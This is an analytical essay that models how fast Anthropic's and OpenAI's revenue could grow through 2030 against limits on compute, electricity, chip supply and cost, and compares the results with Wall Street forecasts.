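- World compute grows 2.3x a year, the pace that ASML's planned machines allow, and Anthropic starts with 6% of it.
- Compute per gigawatt rises by a third each year, so fourfold compute takes three times the power capacity.
- A dollar buys 30% more compute each year, so fourfold compute costs 3.1 times as much.
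- Anthropic starts with 5 gigawatts, which is Measured AI's projection for the end of 2026, and with its third-quarter compute bill of $39 billion a year.

| Third quarter of | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ billion a year | 68 | 680 | 6,800 | 68,000 |
| Share of 2025 world output | 0.06% | 0.6% | 6% | 57% |
| Compute (2026 = 1) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Revenue per unit of compute (2026 = 1) | 1 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 |
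| Share of world compute | 6% | 10% | 18% | 32% |
| Capacity for fourfold compute, GW | 5 | 15 | 45 | 135 |
| Capacity if revenue per gigawatt never rose, GW | 5 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Compute spending, $ billion a year | 39 | 121 | 373 | 1,150 |
| Revenue per compute dollar | $1.72 | $5.60 | $18 | $59 |

Revenue per unit of physical compute has to rise 2.5-fold each year, but revenue per compute dollar has to rise about 3.3-fold, because each dollar buys more compute than it did a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue per compute dollar rose from about $0.09 in 2023 to $1.72 in the third quarter of 2026, according to calculations by the investment bank Baird cited in *Anthropic Aktie*. That averages about 2.6-fold a year, less than the required 3.3-fold, and much of the rise came from no longer serving customers at a loss.

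### Anthropic at tenfold growth

If revenue per gigawatt didn't rise, Anthropic would need 50 gigawatts by the third quarter of 2027. It would have to add 45 gigawatts in a year in which the world's chipmakers will probably make about 37 gigawatts of AI chips. At $50 billion a gigawatt, that would cost $2.25 trillion, almost twice what Goldman Sachs's figures imply the hyperscalers will invest in 2027.

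The 50-gigawatt figure is probably too high, because Anthropic didn't yet have 5 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026. People with knowledge of its plans put its capacity at over 3.5 gigawatts by the end of the year, which would mean roughly 2.5 in the third quarter. Anthropic would then need 25 gigawatts a year later. Even the highest published projection, Measured AI's, is only 9.5 gigawatts at the end of 2027.

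Fourfold growth in compute is also a little optimistic. Starting from 2.5 gigawatts, Anthropic would need 7.5 gigawatts by the third quarter of 2027, but the people who know its plans expect about 7 by the end of that year. On their schedule, compute would grow about 2.9-fold over the twelve months, so revenue per unit of compute would have to rise 3.4-fold for revenue to grow tenfold.

Anthropic has committed about enough money for fourfold growth, though. If its compute spending rose steadily from an annual rate of $39 billion to $121 billion over twelve months, it would pay about $73 billion in that time, and its contracts for the period come to $70.7 billion. The two estimates differ because, with more expensive memory and short-term capacity, the same money may buy less compute than the table assumes.

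Tenfold growth to the third quarter of 2027 is physically possible, but it would use up most of Anthropic's one-time gains. Moving compute from research to serving and widening margins could raise revenue per unit of compute by a factor of 2.7 to 5.5 in total, and 2027 alone would require a factor of 2.5 to 3.4. Customers would also have to spend almost as much on Claude as shoppers spend at Walmart.

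The one-off gains run out between September 2027 and June 2028, even if compute grows fourfold a year. After that, tenfold growth would require customers to pay 2.5 times as much each year for the same computing, while rivals cut their prices.

Revenue in 2028 would also exceed the largest estimates of the market. The bank Oppenheimer values the whole commercial market for AI at $5.3 trillion in 2030, according to another *Anthropic Aktie* article. The investment firm Needham thinks AI could address a tenth of a $56 trillion global labour market, or $5.6 trillion, Asianet Newsable reports. Anthropic alone would pass both figures in July 2028, which would require AI to do much more than these analysts think it can.

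Tenfold growth would become implausible in 2029. That spring, Anthropic's revenue would pass roughly $40 trillion a year, its prospectus's estimate of the value of all the world's knowledge work. At constant revenue per gigawatt, the company would need 5,000 gigawatts that year. The IEA's forecasts imply that the whole world will use about 3,600 gigawatts of electricity on average in 2030.

### Both labs at threefold and twofold growth

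Anthropic and OpenAI together had a revenue run-rate of about $105 billion in August 2026. The table extends it at threefold and twofold annual growth, and compares the results with the capacity the two companies are reported to be planning. For the end of 2027 it uses 11 gigawatts for OpenAI, which plans "low double digits", and 8 for Anthropic. For the end of 2030 it uses 30 gigawatts for each company. The figures for the years between are interpolated, except for Anthropic's 15 gigawatts in 2028.

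| End of | Planned capacity, GW | Threefold: revenue, $ billion a year | Threefold: per GW, $ billion | Twofold: revenue, $ billion a year | Twofold: per GW, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 19 | 476 | 25 | 272 | 14 |
| 2028 | 30 | 1,430 | 48 | 545 | 18 |
| 2029 | 43 | 4,280 | 100 | 1,090 | 25 |
| 2030 | 60 | 12,800 | 214 | 2,180 | 36 |

Parekh cites investor and analyst estimates that a Louisiana site with 245 megawatts of usable compute could bring Anthropic $1.3 billion a month if all of it served customers, or about $64 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, a lab that kept half its compute for research would earn $32 billion a year per gigawatt.

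On the threefold path, the revenue the labs need per gigawatt passes $32 billion during 2028. If they could turn every improvement in chips into revenue, so that a gigawatt earned a third more each year, they would stay on the path until early 2029. But OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt stayed flat from 2023 to 2025, which is evidence against this. By the end of 2029 the two labs would need $100 billion per gigawatt, more than the Louisiana site could earn even if none of its compute went to research. Threefold growth therefore runs into a shortage of compute in 2028 or 2029.

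On the twofold path, revenue per gigawatt doesn't reach $32 billion until the second half of 2030. The first difficulty with this path is paying for the capacity. Parekh puts the lease on the Louisiana chips at about $200 million a month, or $9.8 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, 19 gigawatts would cost $186 billion a year at the end of 2027, or 68% of revenue. Anthropic's share was 58% in the third quarter of 2026, when it made an operating loss.

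The labs could probably pay their bills through 2027. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, Hindustan Times reports, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) cites projections that OpenAI will burn $85 billion in cash over 2026 and 2027. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in November. By the end of 2028 the lease bill would fall to 54% of revenue. Even so, a company growing twofold has little reason to take so much capacity on time, and delaying some of it would be the easiest way to save money.

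Both paths also assume that the planned sites open. OpenAI has committed to spend around $750 billion by the end of the decade. At Louisiana's rate, that would rent about 19 gigawatts on average over four years, so its contracts roughly match its plan. Anthropic has contracted for 15 gigawatts but has assigned only 5.9 to 9.6 of them to specific sites, according to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026). Sites take so long to get power that Anthropic would have to choose the remaining ones very soon for them to open in 2028.

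The 2030 figure is hard to reconcile with the IEA's forecast of electricity use. If Anthropic and OpenAI's 60 gigawatts ran at 70% of capacity, they would use 42 gigawatts, more than three-quarters of the roughly 54 that the IEA expects all the world's AI data centres to use. The two labs had only 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so either the IEA's forecast is much too low or some of the 60 gigawatts will come late.

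So far the two companies have been on the threefold path. Their combined run-rate was about $131 billion at the end of October, against $132 billion on the path. But OpenAI's revenue was flat in November, so Anthropic's run-rate would have had to rise 17% in four weeks, to about $95 billion, to keep the pair on the path.

You and Bye argue that if models and revenue both improve quickly until August 2027, and the combined run-rate passes $300 billion, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if models stop improving then. The run-rate that month would be $315 billion on the threefold path and $210 billion on the twofold path.

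### What forecasters expect

Anthropic's prospectus contains no revenue forecast, as Ehsan noted in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026). The company's reported internal target for 2028 is $190 billion to $200 billion.

Wall Street analysts began publishing forecasts for Anthropic around the time of its share offering. *Anthropic Aktie* gives a consensus of $54.6 billion for 2026 and $126.9 billion for 2027. CNA's *Anthropic draws bullish Wall Street calls ahead of Nasdaq debut* reports that Melius Research and Citizens both expect more than $400 billion by 2029. Seyfferth (2026), in *New Street empfiehlt Anthropic-Aktie mit Kursziel 105 Dollar*, reports that New Street Research expects more than $500 billion in 2030. The table measures growth from the 2026 consensus for Anthropic and from OpenAI's own forecast of $36 billion for 2026.

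| Forecaster | Company | Year | Revenue, $ billion | Growth a year from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' consensus | Anthropic | 2027 | 127 (range 105 to 154) | 2.3x |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | 2027 | 105 | 2.9x |
| Anthropic, reported | Anthropic | 2028 | 190 to 200 | 1.9x |
| Oppenheimer | Anthropic | 2028 | 275 | 2.2x |
| Melius, Citizens | Anthropic | 2029 | over 400 | 1.9x |
| PitchBook, worst to best case | Anthropic | 2030 | 150 to 500 | 1.3x to 1.7x |
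| New Street | Anthropic | 2030 | over 500 | 1.7x |
| Goldman Sachs | Anthropic | 2030 | 685 | 1.9x |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | 2030 | 350 | 1.8x |

No forecaster in the table expects threefold growth to last. OpenAI's forecast comes closest, for a single year, but implies growth of about 1.5x a year from 2027 to 2030. OpenAI's forecast for itself and Goldman's for Anthropic add up to about $1.04 trillion of revenue in 2030, compared with about $1.6 trillion for the two companies on the twofold path.

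Goldman expects Anthropic's compute spending to rise to nearly $400 billion a year and its revenue to $685 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*. That is $1.71 of revenue per compute dollar, almost exactly the third-quarter figure. So even in the most optimistic 2030 forecast in the table, this ratio is about the same as it is now, after rising about 19-fold since 2023. Goldman was also helping to sell the shares, so it had no reason to be pessimistic.

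The PitchBook range comes from Rolfes (2026), *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, which the data firm published in June. Rolfes also calculated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, with gross margins of 40% to 50%, to justify its valuation at the time of $965 billion. Scaling that revenue up to the $1.5 trillion valuation of November's offering gives $540 billion to $700 billion, which is close to Goldman's forecast. To justify the price investors paid in November, revenue would have to roughly double each year, rather than grow tenfold.

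### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasts for Anthropic have mostly been too low. In mid-2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's base case for that year was $2 billion of revenue and its optimistic case was $4 billion, but it booked $4.59 billion. The optimistic cases of Anthropic and OpenAI for 2027 added up to $85 billion. If revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third, the two companies will take in about $83 billion this year, almost reaching that figure a year early.

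Rolfes's forecast went out of date faster. In June he thought Anthropic would probably book $35 billion to $44 billion in 2026. It had booked $33 billion by the end of September, so a fourth quarter equal to the third would bring the total to $50 billion. One well-known scenario from 2025 had a fictional leading lab reaching $100 billion a year by mid-2027, and a sceptic objected that it based its assumption of tripling revenue on two data points about OpenAI. At October's pace of growth, Anthropic would reach $100 billion a year this month.

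OpenAI's recent record is worse. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) measured growth of 3.2x a year up to a run-rate of $13 billion. Extending that trend gives about $42 billion for August 2026, close to the just over $40 billion the company reportedly had. For the end of November it gives $58 billion, but the company had $50 billion.

Forecasts made in 2025 and early 2026 were too low, but the current ones may not be, because analysts now start from figures that include the jump in coding agents that earlier forecasters missed. They expect growth to slow further in the short run. The 2026 consensus leaves about $21.4 billion for the fourth quarter, up 26% from the third, which is a rate of 2.5x a year. Anthropic's run-rate rose 14% in October alone, so the fourth-quarter consensus, at least, looks low.

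The AI Futures Project has been more cautious about forecasting revenue than capabilities. When asked early in 2026 to forecast the two labs' revenue at the end of the year, its forecasters replied in comments on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that they had no confident answer. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach certain capabilities, and it put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The project has proposed a model relating revenue to automation, which would connect the two kinds of forecast.

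Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder is mid-2028. By then Anthropic would have revenue of about $5 trillion a year at tenfold growth, while the two labs together would have about $820 billion at threefold growth and $385 billion at twofold. All three figures fall inside Larsen's range of $100 billion to $10 trillion for the arrival of AGI, so even if he is right, the range does little to show which path the labs will be on when coding is automated.

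### If AI speeds up the whole economy

All the limits so far are based on the assumption that the world economy and the industries that build chips and power plants will continue at roughly their usual pace. AI could change that pace. Santaniello and Moroz, of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, describe three possible outcomes in *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact* (2026). AI could help workers produce more for years, it could replace them and raise output while employment falls, or companies could borrow heavily for a boom that disappoints.

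A bigger economy would barely extend how long tenfold growth could last. If the world economy suddenly doubled, Anthropic's revenue would match it only 3.6 months later. Economic growth of 20% a year, the top of the range Amodei thought possible, would delay that date by about three months compared with growth of 5%.

It matters much more at threefold growth. In 2030 the two labs' run-rate would rise by $8.6 trillion. If world output grows 5% a year in dollars, it will rise by about $7 trillion that year, so the rest of the economy would have to shrink. For the rest to keep growing at 5%, world output would have to grow by about 11%. Threefold growth to 2030 therefore more or less requires the kind of acceleration Amodei describes. Without it, most of the labs' revenue would have to come out of what companies now pay their staff, as in the outcome where AI replaces workers.

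Published estimates of AI's benefits are also too small to support threefold growth. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC puts AI's cumulative effect on the world economy at $22.5 trillion through 2031, a figure Anthropic says is probably too low. At threefold growth, the two labs would collect about $11.6 trillion by the end of 2030, about half of IDC's total, which covers one more year. At twofold growth, they would collect about $3 trillion.

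Faster economic growth also wouldn't increase the supply of compute unless chips and power arrived faster too. Suppose AI halved the time needed for every round of expansion, from building fabs and lithography machines to connecting data centres, and each round still added the same proportion of capacity. Chip output would then grow about 4.8x a year (2.2 × 2.2) instead of 2.2x. For output to grow tenfold a year, every round would have to happen almost three times as fast as it does now.

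The speed-up has to reach every part of the supply chain, since faster fabs would help little without ASML's mirrors. In power, for example, planning alone achieves little. Better Data Center Project counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants that would directly supply American data centres, while the IEA expects at most 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030. To close that gap, AI would have to help factories make turbines faster.

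Timing is the other difficulty. If AI became good enough in mid-2027 to halve construction times, a fab started then would take 12 to 18 months to build instead of two to three years, so it would start producing chips in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. By then, tenfold growth would already have taken Anthropic past the $5.3 trillion that Oppenheimer forecasts for the entire market in 2030.

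The threefold path doesn't run short of compute until 2028 or 2029, so the extra chips could arrive in time to extend it. That would take a very large change, starting within about a year, in industries where AI has made little visible difference so far.
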